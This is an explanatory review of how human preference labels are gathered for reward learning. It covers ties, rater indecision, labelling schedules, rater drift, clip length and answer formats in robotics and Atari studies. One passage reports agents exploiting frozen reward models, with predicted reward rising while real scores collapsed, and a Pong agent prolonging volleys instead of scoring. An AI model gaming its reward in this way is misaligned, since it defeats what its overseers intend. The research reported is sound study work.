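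Finally, Liu and colleagues asked two language models to find ties in the chatbot data. Among more than 160,000 pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553. This fourfold gap shows how much the number of ties depends on how similar two responses must be for a judge to call them tied. The more ties the training data contained, the more the Rao-Kupper version improved on ordinary DPO. They name the lack of ties from human raters as their main limitation.

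A model built for ties doesn't always fit better than a simple rule. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) ranked algorithms by how often one beat another. To the researchers' surprise, Davidson's model, which includes ties as an outcome, fit the results significantly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side. The data were not human judgements, but the result is a reason to test whether a tie model fits real labels better before using one.

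### How often can people not decide?

Kadokawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at five body heights and five tilts, which gave 25 ways of walking. Five people each judged the same 105 pairs of walks. A reference video at the top of the screen showed the ideal walk, with the two candidates below it. Participants chose the candidate closer to the reference, or "Can't decide". They had to consider both height and tilt but could weigh them as they liked. An answer took about 7 seconds on average.

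The researchers measured how far each walk was from the ideal and sorted the pairs by the gap between the two distances:

- Among pairs with the smallest gaps, people couldn't decide on about 60%.
- When the gap was above 0.4 on the researchers' scale, everyone could always decide.
- When people did express a preference, it was correct over 80% of the time at every level, and always correct when the gap was above 0.3.

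These pairs were close in quality but not necessarily in appearance. One robot could be too tall and the other too tilted, and a participant could easily see the difference without knowing which was worse. So "can't decide" is closer to a tie here than to the confusion the 2017 button was meant for.

The accuracy on close pairs suggests that people can tell fairly well when they don't know which clip is better. But that accuracy was measured on only five people, who had the right answer on the screen beside the clips. Raters usually have to remember the goal, so they may be less accurate or more often undecided.

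Kadokawa and colleagues keep undecided pairs out of the reward model but use them to train a second network, which predicts which behaviours people can tell apart. The robot then earns extra reward for walking in ways that differ recognisably from its earlier attempts, and the system favours pairs that people should find easy to judge. It also trains each new policy from scratch, because a policy that builds on the last one tends to produce similar clips.

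In simulation, this method needed the fewest comparisons. Methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to learn the target walk within 2,000 comparisons when the simulated rater could only tell very different walks apart. Part of this method's advantage comes from retraining, because it still beat the simplest single-policy method when the rater could judge every pair.

### Can a system ask easier questions?

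If many pairs are too close to judge, a system could choose different ones. But a learning algorithm tends to choose close pairs, because it selects the pairs whose labels it predicts with the least certainty.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the possibilities in half, but nobody can see that difference.

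They traced the problem to a popular rule called *volume removal*, which picks the question expected to rule out the most wrong guesses about what the person wants. They proved that two identical clips get the best possible score under this rule. The algorithm can't predict which clip the person will choose, so the rule rates the question as highly informative, although the answer will provide no information.

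Their alternative, *information gain*, subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

$$\text{information gain} = \underbrace{H(\text{answer})}_{\text{robot's uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{goal})\right]}_{\text{person's uncertainty}}$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and a coin flip has 1 bit. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to both answers. If people pick the speed they prefer only 55% of the time, as with 4.9 and 5.1, the gain is 1 − 0.993 = 0.007 bits. If they pick it 95% of the time, as might happen with an easier choice like 3 and 7, the gain is 1 − 0.286 = 0.71 bits, about 100 times as much.

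In simulations and a study with a real robot, users found these questions easier and the robot learned faster. An extended version of the method accepts an "About Equal" answer and stops asking when the best remaining question would take the person more effort than it was worth.

Bıyık and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, which lets the robot estimate what a person can distinguish. With a neural network as the reward model, a system has to learn this from experience. *CLARIFY* does so in four steps:

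1. A network turns each clip into a point in an abstract space.
2. Training moves two clips apart if the rater could rank them and together if the rater couldn't. It also keeps winners near other winners and losers near other losers.
3. For new pairs, the system measures the distance between the points and favours distances at which earlier pairs were mostly clear.
4. From what remains, it picks the pairs on which its reward models disagree most.

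The researchers tested this with people on a Walker task. They compared it with OPRL, an earlier method that picks pairs by disagreement alone, much like the 2017 system. Each method had three runs with 100 pairs each:

| | *CLARIFY* | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could rank | 63% | 53% |
| Rankings that matched the programmed reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average return | 421 | 266 |

The difference in accuracy matters more than the extra labels. If mistakes were random, 63 labels with 87% accuracy would carry as much information as about 35 correct ones, and 53 labels with 67% accuracy as much as about 6. Labels on clear pairs also match the programmed reward more often because those pairs are easier to judge, so the higher return is more convincing evidence than the higher accuracy. Both policies still scored far below the policy trained on the programmed reward, which reached 830.

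When the researchers went further and chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate with a simulated rater fell from 78% to 61% on turning a dial and from 68% to 49% on sweeping an object into a hole. They suspect that these pairs were too similar to one another. With human labels, Metcalf and colleagues similarly found that the pairs raters agreed on most were less useful on average than random ones.

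Ni and colleagues use movement as a simpler test for easy pairs. They avoid clips in which the robot arm barely moves, and prefer pairs where the arm moves in different directions in the two clips. Adding this rule and a new exploration method to PEBBLE raised average success on six tasks from 53% to 86%. But the labels in these simulations came from a program, for which no pair is hard to label, so the gain doesn't show that people would find the pairs easier.

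### Should raters have to choose?

Some protocols remove the tie button. The main argument is that people often have a slight preference that they would not bother to report if they could choose a tie. Forcing a choice recovers that preference, and random guesses should cancel out if there are enough of them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* assumes in its simplest model that an indifferent person picks either clip with equal probability. With 50 raters per pair, a tie would then show up as a nearly even vote.

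*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), a guideline for rating chatbots, gives raters a scale from 1 to 8 with no neutral point. Raters who think two responses are equally good must pick 4 or 5, which record a slight preference for one of them. Unlike a forced choice between two buttons, a 4 or 5 still shows that the preference is weak, so researchers can treat it as a tie later. Raters can also skip a question on an unfamiliar topic, so they have to choose a side when they see no difference but not when they can't judge.

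The result from Kadokawa and colleagues gives a rough idea of what forcing a choice would cost when there are only two buttons. Take 100 of their closest pairs, and suppose that people can decide on 40 of them with 80% accuracy:

- With a "can't decide" button, the 40 labels carry as much information as about 14 correct ones.
- If people must choose and guess at random on the other 60, overall accuracy falls to 62%. The 100 labels are then worth only about 6 correct ones, because the reward model can't tell the guesses from the real preferences.

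Forcing a choice would help only if people were right on at least 62% of the pairs they would rather leave undecided. Kadokawa and colleagues didn't ask anyone to guess, so we can't tell from their data whether people would reach that. A researcher could find out by asking raters to choose after each "can't decide" and storing both answers.

Guesses may not be random. A rater who sees no important difference between two clips may choose by an irrelevant one, such as which video is smoother or which robot is nearer the middle of the screen. If many raters do this, their choices won't cancel out, and the reward model will learn a preference that none of them would endorse. A tie button protects against this. So does a written tie-breaker, like the height rule for the Hopper, which at least makes everyone judge close pairs in the same intended way.

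The case for a separate button is stronger for pairs that raters can't judge at all. If a pendulum is off the screen, a forced answer gives no information about it. Even a project that plans to delete these pairs should record which button the rater pressed, because nobody can later tell real ties from confusion if both are stored only as half votes.

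## Does it matter when raters label?

The clips that raters compare come from the agent's current policy, so the clips change as the agent learns. Someone who gives 500 labels in one sitting mostly judges the policy's behaviour around that time, and the reward model learns little about other behaviour.

### What happens if all the labels come at the start?

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every label at the beginning of training. The results were poor, and in Pong they were sometimes bizarre. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

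A program supplied these labels, so rater error can't be the cause. The researchers attribute this to the agent meeting different situations as it learns, so the reward model learns only part of the true reward from early labels. In Pong, for example, an untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good.

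The labels from a whole training run can also be too few to train a new agent reliably on the finished reward model. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward kept rising while their real scores collapsed. A frozen model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than one that kept learning alongside the agent.

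If raters keep labelling while the agent trains, they see a loophole once the agent uses it often, and can mark those clips down. Some agents' scores still dropped temporarily, especially when the labels were noisy, but lasting exploitation appeared only when the reward model was frozen.

### The 2017 schedules

The labels therefore have to be spread over training, and the *labelling schedule* sets how many raters answer at each stage. Christiano and colleagues used a large first batch followed by a falling rate:

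| | First batch, from an untrained policy | Labelling rate after $T$ steps is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 25% of all labels | $\dfrac{2\text{ million}}{T + 2\text{ million}}$ |
| Atari games | 500 labels | $\dfrac{5\text{ million}}{T + 5\text{ million}}$ |

For the games, the labelling rate fell in steps every 5 million frames. The researchers call this *label annealing*. The early labels give the agent a usable reward from the start, and the later ones keep the reward model up to date as the agent reaches new situations.

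To see how many labels fall due in any period, we add up the rate over time. If $c$ is the constant in the formula (2 million for robots) and the run lasts $L$ steps, the share of the later labels due by step $t$ is

$$\frac{\ln(1 + t/c)}{\ln(1 + L/c)}$$

Take a robot run of 10 million steps with 700 labels. The first batch contains 175, which leaves 525:

| Steps | Share of later labels | Approximate number |
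|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 million | 39% | 203 |
| 2 to 4 million | 23% | 119 |
| 4 to 6 million | 16% | 84 |
| 6 to 8 million | 12% | 65 |
| 8 to 10 million | 10% | 53 |

A rater who is absent for the first 2 million steps misses 39% of the later labels. At four seconds a pair, the rater could replace the missed labels in under 15 minutes. But by then the policy has trained for 2 million steps with a reward model trained on only 175 comparisons of random movement, and the replacement labels all arrive at once.

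If raters are absent for the last 2 million steps, we lose only 10% of the labels, but the absence isn't necessarily less harmful. No one would label a loophole that the agent discovers late in training.

### What happened with real contractors?

The contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet. They could start up to 10 minutes early or late for the robots and up to 30 minutes for the games. When the server had no clips ready, they were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page, or to send a message if the problem lasted longer. Christiano and colleagues tried to follow the falling labelling rate with human labels too, but could only do so approximately because contractors worked at uneven speeds.

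The Atari schedule would be awkward for anyone to follow. A run took about a day. If the agent trained at a steady speed, the formula gives about 870 labels an hour at first, which is nearly non-stop work for one person, and about 80 an hour by the end, or one pair every 45 seconds. Few people would sit at a screen for hours to keep to this schedule, so labels come in sessions.

The leeway also matters more at the start of such a run, when a contractor who begins half an hour late puts the schedule about 400 labels behind. The same delay at the end puts it about 40 behind.

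The only visible incident involved the Hopper, the one-legged robot, whose progress with human labels was irregular. The researchers attribute this to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule, but they don't say whether this person worked too early, too late or too fast.

This is a single run, and nobody repeated it with the same labels on the proper schedule. The 2017 method was generally less stable when the agent trained on a learned reward, so some of the irregularity might have appeared anyway. Uneven labelling was also one suspected reason for the gap between human and synthetic labels in the games.

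Ibarz's team provides some indirect evidence that moderate delays are tolerable. They trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, with 6,800 labels on the same falling schedule as the 2017 games. The synthetic labeller answered after every round, but the human contractors answered about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. By the formula, the contractors labelled roughly 565 pairs in their first session after the initial batch and about 58 in their last.

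The reward model trained on human labels could therefore be more than a million steps out of date. Yet in most of the nine games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones. The agents' head start from expert demonstrations probably helped.

### Does the shape of the schedule matter?

There is an argument for asking more questions later in training, which is the opposite of what the 2017 team did. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) considers a system that collects recordings one at a time and asks for the same number of labels after each. If it draws pairs at random from everything collected so far, early recordings have many more chances to be picked. With $N$ recordings in total, the expected number of labels for a pair is proportional to

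$$\frac{N}{m-1} - 1$$

where $m$ is the position of the later recording in the pair. With 100 recordings, a pair completed by the 11th gets nine times as many labels as a pair completed by the 51st. The paper derives a schedule that evens this out. One can see why such a schedule has to grow: the 11th recording can form 10 new pairs with earlier ones, while the 51st can form 50.

Spreading labels evenly across recordings is not necessarily a good approach. Early recordings may need more labels because the agent depends on them to get started, or fewer because they show behaviour it soon abandons.

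Lee and colleagues tested the question directly in B-Pref, using the PEBBLE algorithm and a synthetic labeller that made no mistakes. They compared three schedules with the same total number of labels:

- *Uniform*: every session has the same number of questions.
- *Decreasing*: the number is proportional to $\frac{T}{t+T}$, and the first session is twice as large as in the uniform schedule.
- *Increasing*: the number is proportional to $\frac{T+t}{T}$, and the first session is half as large.

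Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the length of an episode. Over ten runs per condition, in most environments, neither changing schedule did much better than the uniform one. The researchers suggest that a schedule that adapts to the agent's progress might do better, but they did not test one.

The result makes it hard to argue for the exact 2017 formula. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a contractor is absent, because all three schedules delivered labels at regular intervals throughout the labelling period. PEBBLE also depends less on early labels, because it explores before asking its first question, so even the first clips are varied.

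### How can a system cope with late or uneven labels?

For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the most recent 3,000 labels. A hundred new labels then make up 3.3% of the training data, compared with 1.8% if they had kept all 5,500, so the reward model adapts faster to new behaviour. By the end of a 50-million-step run, the oldest remaining label dates from about step 8 million, and no comparisons of the untrained policy remain.

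Keeping only the most recent labels helps when old labels outnumber new ones, but it can worsen the effect of a burst of labelling. A contractor who works for two hours at four seconds a pair produces 1,800 labels, which is 60% of the 3,000-label buffer. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label instead. Neither team compared the two policies on the same runs.

PEBBLE requests labels in rounds at set points in training. For the Walker task, with a budget of 1,000 labels, it requests 100 every 20,000 steps. If the agent waits until each round is complete, a late rater delays training but doesn't change which stage of behaviour the labels cover.

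Waiting for labels is a much bigger problem with a real robot than in a simulator. Several people can shorten the wait by sharing a round of labelling, which *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) notes as an advantage of its own method of collecting comparisons in batches. One person needs nearly seven minutes to label 100 pairs, while ten people sharing them need less than one minute.

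Raters also have to keep labelling for enough rounds. In the two-legged figure experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, described earlier, the policies trained on human labels fell behind only after the tenth and last round.

*Updating old rewards.* Some learning algorithms reuse recorded experience, together with the reward the agent received at the time. When a late label changes the reward model, those stored rewards become outdated. PEBBLE, the method Lee and colleagues describe, recalculates all of them each time the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues avoid outdated rewards by calculating each reward only when the agent reuses the experience. With either method, a late label still changes what the agent learns from its past, but it can't recover the time spent pursuing the wrong behaviour.

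### Can raters label whenever they like?

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, went further and designed a method, HuGE, for labels that arrive at any time. It works on tasks where the robot has to reach a known goal, such as moving an object to a certain place:

1. Raters see two situations the robot has reached and say which is closer to the goal. These are single states, not clips.
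2. A network learns from the answers to estimate how far any situation is from the goal.
3. The robot returns to a situation that seems close to the goal and explores from there.
4. The policy learns from the robot's own recordings. If the robot ended up at the table, the recording becomes an example of how to reach the table, whatever the robot had been trying to do.

The labels affect only where the robot explores. If they are late or wrong, it explores less efficiently, but the policy still learns correct routes to the places it has reached. In the 2017 method, by contrast, faulty labels change the policy's goal.

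Torne's team tested HuGE on a simulated kitchen task with 109 people in 13 countries, who could label at any time of day. The researchers suggested that each person give 30 labels, which took under two minutes. With 2,678 of these labels, the robot learned faster than with synthetic ones. It also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people, but this may be because it had more labels, not because more people gave them.

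The team also varied how often a synthetic labeller answered questions in a simulated navigation task, from after every episode to once every 500 episodes. With more frequent labelling, the robot needed fewer steps but more labels in total. The researchers recommend labelling less often in simulation, where extra steps are easy to run, and more often on a real robot, whose time is usually the limiting factor.

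Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, extended the method to robots that nobody puts back at the starting point after each attempt. They took raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks:

| Real-robot task | Labels | Raters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheeled robot crosses a furnished room | 453 | 40 | 8 hours |
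| A robot arm pushes an object across a table | 200 | 22 | 1 hour |

Both robots learned their tasks after starting from about ten demonstrations each. The wheeled robot received about one label a minute, and each person gave about 11 labels. In a related simulated experiment, people earned 50 cents for answering 12 questions, which took about two minutes. Four of those questions had known answers, and the researchers rejected 12 of 78 people for failing this check or leaving questions unanswered.

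Many short visits from different people solve much of the scheduling problem, because no single absence leaves a long gap. But the real-robot runs weren't compared with runs on a fixed timetable, so they don't show how much the irregular labels harmed learning. The approach also requires a goal that someone can specify as a situation to reach. A picture of the final position wouldn't describe a backflip or a natural walk, because these are ways of moving.

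### Do raters change over time?

A schedule that spreads labels over hours or days also gives raters time to change. They can get tired, and their idea of good behaviour can shift. (Fatigue is one suspected reason why the regret training described earlier failed to carry over to a second game.)

A rater who becomes stricter as the agent improves will think less of both clips in a comparison, so their order stays the same. But the order can change if the rater starts to care about different things, or cares more about one of them. In the earlier Walker example, a one-legged hop covered 2 metres and a normal walk covered 1.2. A rater who thinks a normal gait is worth an extra half metre prefers the hop. If the same person has seen hundreds of ugly hops by the evening and now thinks a normal gait is worth an extra metre, they prefer the walk. The reward model then receives two contradictory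 labels, and a buffer of recent labels would keep only those that reflect the evening's standard.

The repeated pairs suggested earlier as a consistency check could also show whether a rater changes over time. If a rater mislabels 10% of pairs at random, two answers to the same pair will differ 18% of the time, however long the gap between them. If answers given ten minutes apart differ on 18% of pairs and answers given three hours apart differ on 30%, the rater has changed. The cause could be fatigue, which should wear off after a night's rest and produce errors in both directions, or a new standard, which should last and shift answers in one direction. The test works only if raters don't recognise the repeated pairs.

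Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for auditing such changes in people who compare answers from language models. They define a *rater state shift* as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition, including mood and attention, during the work. They hypothesise that people under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

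Their argument about averaging applies to any labels. If a share $f$ of labels comes from people in a changed state, and that state raises the chance of preferring one answer by $\delta$, the overall preference becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the preference without the shift. If 20% of labels are affected and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. Like any systematic bias, the 3 points remain however many labels there are. In the Bradley-Terry model, they correspond to a difference in reward of about 0.12.

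Shared working conditions cause a further problem, because raters whose answers change together provide less independent evidence. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. Their answers provide about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The shift stays the same size, but researchers can measure it less precisely.

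These figures are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have collected no data. They say direct evidence about strain among people who rank answers is limited. One of their five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records on individual raters, which companies keep private.

Their planned pilot would instead give 200 prompts to three versions of one public language model and measure the style of the answers. They acknowledge that even a positive result would not show that the raters' condition caused the style. So far, the framework explains how a shift could survive averaging and what to look for, but it does not show whether this happens.

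Someone comparing clips of a walking robot is more likely to be bored than distressed, so the specific hypothesis may not transfer, but the proposed checks do. They include looking for changes within a work session, and for changes that affect many raters at once, after allowing for changes in the task and instructions. A robotics project can run these checks if it stores the time and the rater's identity with every label. It would also need to mix some early clips into later sessions, because otherwise a change in the labels could come from either the rater or the robot.

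## Do clip length and the form of the answer affect label quality?

In an hour, a rater can label a few long clips or many short ones. Researchers can also ask for a score or a mark on a timeline instead of a choice between two clips. These answers may provide more information for training the reward model, but they may be less reliable.

### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They tried to use the shortest clips for which this rough proportionality held.

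An example with made-up numbers shows why this is sensible. Suppose that a rater needs 2 seconds for every second of clip, but never less than 3 seconds, and that the value of a label grows with the square root of the clip's length:

| Clip length | Time per answer | Value per label | Value per minute of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 s | 0.71 | 14 |
| 1.5 s | 3 s | 1.22 | 24 |
| 6 s | 12 s | 2.45 | 12 |

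Compared with a 1.5-second clip, a half-second clip gives less information and saves no time. A 6-second clip doubles the value of each label but takes four times as long.

The 2017 paper describes these findings in words, without timings for each clip length. The researchers also trained a reward model on comparisons of single frames, but only for the robots, because their reward model for Atari needs four frames in a row. Single frames did much worse, and matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program gave these labels, so the difference comes from the information in the clips and not from how easily people understand them.

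Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole recordings. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average.

Knox and colleagues varied clip length from 1 to 20 moves in their delivery game, again with synthetic labels. The benefit of longer clips ranged from large to none, depending on the condition.

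Assmus and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using clips of middle length. They assume that raters also guess what follows the clip, and these guesses are partly wrong. In a one-step clip, the guess makes up nearly the whole judgement, and collecting more labels doesn't remove its error. In a longer clip, the guess concerns a more distant future, which counts for less. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, the error keeps 61% of its weight with 50-step clips and 13% with 200-step clips. But 10,000 steps of footage make 100 pairs of 50-step clips and only 25 pairs of 200-step clips, so using longer clips leads to more random error.

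Many later studies have used clips of similar length to those in 2017. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people watched two-second clips one after the other, so they had to remember the first while watching the second. In *STAIR* (2025), which deals with multi-stage tasks, the researchers compared clips of about one second.

| Study | Task | Clip length | Steps |
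|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Robots | 1.5 s | 15 to 60 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari | 1.7 s | 25 |
| *S-EPOA* | Robots | 1.5 s | 50 |
| *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* | Swinging up a pole | 2 s | 50 |
| *STAIR* | Tasks with stages | 1 s | 20 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Walking and running robots | 4 s | 200 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Robot hand, driving | 3.3 s | 50 |
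| Yuan and colleagues | Atari | 2 s | 40 |

A clip's length in steps means little by itself, because 50 steps can last from 1.5 to 3.3 seconds on screen. Playback speed also matters, because it changes how fast things appear to move. Each step of the driving task covers a tenth of a second, so raters saw 50 steps, or five seconds of traffic, in 3.3 seconds of video, and cars seemed to move about 50% faster than they actually did.

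### Why not ask for scores?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in 2017 because people gave them more consistently. The difference was clearest on the robots and on new behaviours such as the backflip, but they did not publish measurements of it. They did test how well a reward model learns from each kind of answer when every answer is exact, using a program to supply either comparisons or the true total reward of each clip.

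On the robots, comparisons worked much better than exact scores, even though a score contains more information. The researchers think this is probably because the size of the rewards varies a lot. A model that learns from scores is trained to reduce its squared error, and clips with large rewards dominate that error. Predicting 360 for a clip worth 400 gives a squared error of 1,600, while predicting 10 for a clip worth 2 gives only 64, even though the second mistake may rank that clip above a better one.

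In the Atari games, the researchers limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which largely removed this problem. Scores and comparisons then gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better across games. The case for comparisons in games therefore depends on how people answer, which this test did not examine.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* argues for rating single clips instead of comparing pairs. A comparison takes two clips to produce one label, provides at most one bit of information, and doesn't show whether either clip is any good. The paper cites earlier work in which people found rating less effortful than comparing. Its own eight participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they made no comparisons, so their answers don't show which is easier.

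Participants could choose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12, so a grade of 4 could be one person's best and another's below average. To handle this, the method uses only the order of the grades. It draws one clip from each grade and trains the reward model to rank those clips in the same order. The study also trained separate reward models for each person, so it didn't have to reconcile different people's scales, as a project that pools ratings from many people would.

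AI models that judge robot videos also seem to do better with pairs. In *TrustRoboReward*, the model's judgements of pairs correlated with human preferences at 0.55, compared with 0.42 for its scores of single videos.

### What goes wrong with long tasks?

A hopping robot repeats the same movement, so any two clips of it are fairly easy to compare. A robot that folds a towel might go through eight stages, from pulling the towel out of a pile to putting it in a box. If the stages are equally long, two clips picked at random will come from different stages seven times out of eight.

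Suppose one clip shows a robot neatly flattening a towel, and the other shows it clumsily making the last fold. A rater judging progress will choose the last fold, while a rater judging skill will choose the flattening. The 2017 rule that raters should ignore how the agent got into its situation favours skill. But a reward model that learns to reward only skill may give the robot little reason to move on to the next stage.

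Whole recordings avoid this mismatch, but each takes minutes to watch and produces only one label. They can also be hard to rank. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one attempt that is faster and another that is safer.

Researchers still use the two-clip format for shorter tasks. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not authors each compared 50 pairs of clips of a robot arm pressing a button and 50 pairs of it opening a door.

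### Progress, regress or no change

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask raters to compare two moments from the same recording. The rater answers +1 if the robot has got closer to the goal, −1 if it has moved away or made an error, and 0 if little has changed. A reward model learns to predict these answers, and the system adds up the predictions to estimate how much of the task is complete at each moment.

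Five raters tried both the three-way answer and marking where each stage begins and ends on towel folding. In an eight-hour shift, one rater could label 250 samples with the three-way answer (1.9 minutes each) or 100 with stage boundaries (4.8 minutes each).

The paper doesn't define "sample". The towel recordings last 74 seconds on average, so if a sample is one recording, each minute of video took about 1.6 minutes to label with the three-way answer and about 3.9 minutes with the boundaries.

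Mao and colleagues claim high consistency between raters but report no agreement figure. As evidence of label quality, they report that three-way labels led to smooth progress curves, while stage boundaries led to stepped ones. A smooth curve is more useful for training if it is accurate, but a curve can be smooth without being accurate. The steps are also expected, because stage boundaries contain no information about what happens within a stage.

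### Four formats on the same recordings

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, ran a broader comparison, with 12 raters and 100 recordings. The raters used four formats:

- *Direct scoring*: they gave numerical progress scores.
- *Action quality*: they marked stretches where the robot did poorly, such as holding a screw out of line, or lost progress, such as dropping it.
- *Subtask boundaries*: they marked where each part of the task was finished.
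- *Combined*: they marked both boundaries and action quality.

Two other people then reviewed each annotation together and accepted it if it followed the written protocol and needed no revision.

| Format | Share accepted | Minutes per minute of video | Time for a four-minute recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.76 | 2.6 | 10.4 minutes |
| Action quality | 0.90 | 1.4 | 5.6 minutes |
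| Subtask boundaries | 0.96 | 1.1 | 4.4 minutes |
| Combined | 0.90 | 1.5 | 6.0 minutes |

Direct scoring was the slowest format and had the lowest acceptance, which fits the 2017 team's impression that people find it hard to give scores. But acceptance measures whether raters followed the protocol, not whether their labels were accurate. A simpler protocol is easier to follow, so marking subtask boundaries has an advantage on this measure even though it misses every failure within a subtask.

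Both teams designed the format they recommend. Mao and colleagues favour the three-way answer, and Cao and colleagues the combined format, although it was slower than boundaries alone and had lower acceptance. Their reason is what it can record. Take a robot that is building a model aeroplane in nine steps and drops the screw during the seventh. With boundaries only, the progress curve keeps rising as if nothing had happened. With action quality only, it falls to zero, as if the six finished steps had been undone. The combined format gives

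$$\text{progress} = \frac{k + p}{K}$$

where $k$ is the number of finished steps, $p$ is the progress within the current one and $K$ is the total. When the screw falls, $p$ drops to zero and the robot keeps its 6/9.

This format moves some of the reward design from the raters to the researchers, who choose the numbers instead. They decided that progress should rise 20 times as fast during normal work as during poor work. For the screw, they studied more than 20 trials and decided that an attempt could reach at most 95% before a failure.

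Marking stage boundaries was the slower format in one study and the fastest in the other. The tasks may partly explain this, since it is easier to tell when a screw is in its hole than when a towel has become flat. The formats that stage boundaries were compared with also differed. Raters in Cao and colleagues' study marked only the stretches where something went wrong, while the three-way answer in Mao and colleagues' study also covered normal progress.

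*HELP* (2026) has raters give even more detail. They mark the moments when a task advances, stalls, slips back or recovers. For each moment, they describe what happened, why it counts as progress or failure, and how to correct it.

### Did better labels produce better robots?

Mao and colleagues tested their labels on the towel-folding robot. They trained it to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the reward model credited with progress:

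| Labels and reward model | Way of weighting actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | All actions equal | 62.1% |
| Stage boundaries, earlier model (SARM) | Earlier method | 78.5% |
| Three-way answers, new model (ARM) | Earlier method | 92.3% |
| Three-way answers, new model (ARM) | New method | 99.4% |

They credit the labels with the rise from 78.5% to 92.3%, but the reward model changed at the same time. Training the same reward model on each kind of label separately could have distinguished the two effects.

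Cao and colleagues came closer to this by training an existing reward model, RoboMeter, on either its original progress targets or targets built from the combined format. They then checked how often it scored a well-executed moment above a badly executed one from the same subtask. The combined format raised this rate from 64% to 84% for the aeroplane and from 76% to 87% for a toy car, where guessing would give 50%. The test used only 12 badly executed moments per task and didn't include the other three formats from the rating study.

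The robot experiments with Grana don't test the labels, because Grana and SARM2, a rival reward model, learned from the same annotations. The aeroplane robot succeeded in 58% of 12 trials when Grana's progress estimates determined which actions to copy, compared with 33% for SARM2, but this difference can't come from the form of the answer.

### Can raters judge one criterion at a time?

Raters who can give only one answer about two clips must weigh speed against gait, or follow instructions that rank them. Yuan and colleagues also tried *attribute feedback*, in which raters compare two clips separately on each of several attributes. For a simulated Walker, the attributes were speed, stride, torso height, which leg it favours and how human its movement looks. Raters could call the clips equal on any attribute.

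Comparing clips on one attribute at a time resolves the earlier disagreement over the one-legged hop and the shorter normal walk. The rater can correctly say that the hop is faster and the walk more humanlike. A network learns to rate each clip from 0 to 1 on each attribute. Someone then chooses a target for each attribute, and the system ranks clips by how close their ratings are to the targets.

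Suppose the hopping robot scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for humanness, and the walking robot scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the target is 1 for both attributes, the walker is closer (a distance of 0.51 against 0.81). If the target for humanness is 0.2 and the target for speed is still 1, the hopper is closer (0.10 against 0.86). The same labels can serve either goal, and the person who sets the targets decides how the attributes trade off.

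Yuan and colleagues collected 4,000 comparisons this way and trained a Walker that changed its speed and height when they changed the targets. They did not compare the results with those from a single overall answer. Five judgements per pair presumably take longer than one.

Torne and colleagues let raters name their own criteria, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and compare whole recordings on each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the resulting policies beat methods that used success signals or single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. The policies also received a separate score for each criterion during training, so part of the gain may come from how they were trained rather than from what raters were asked.
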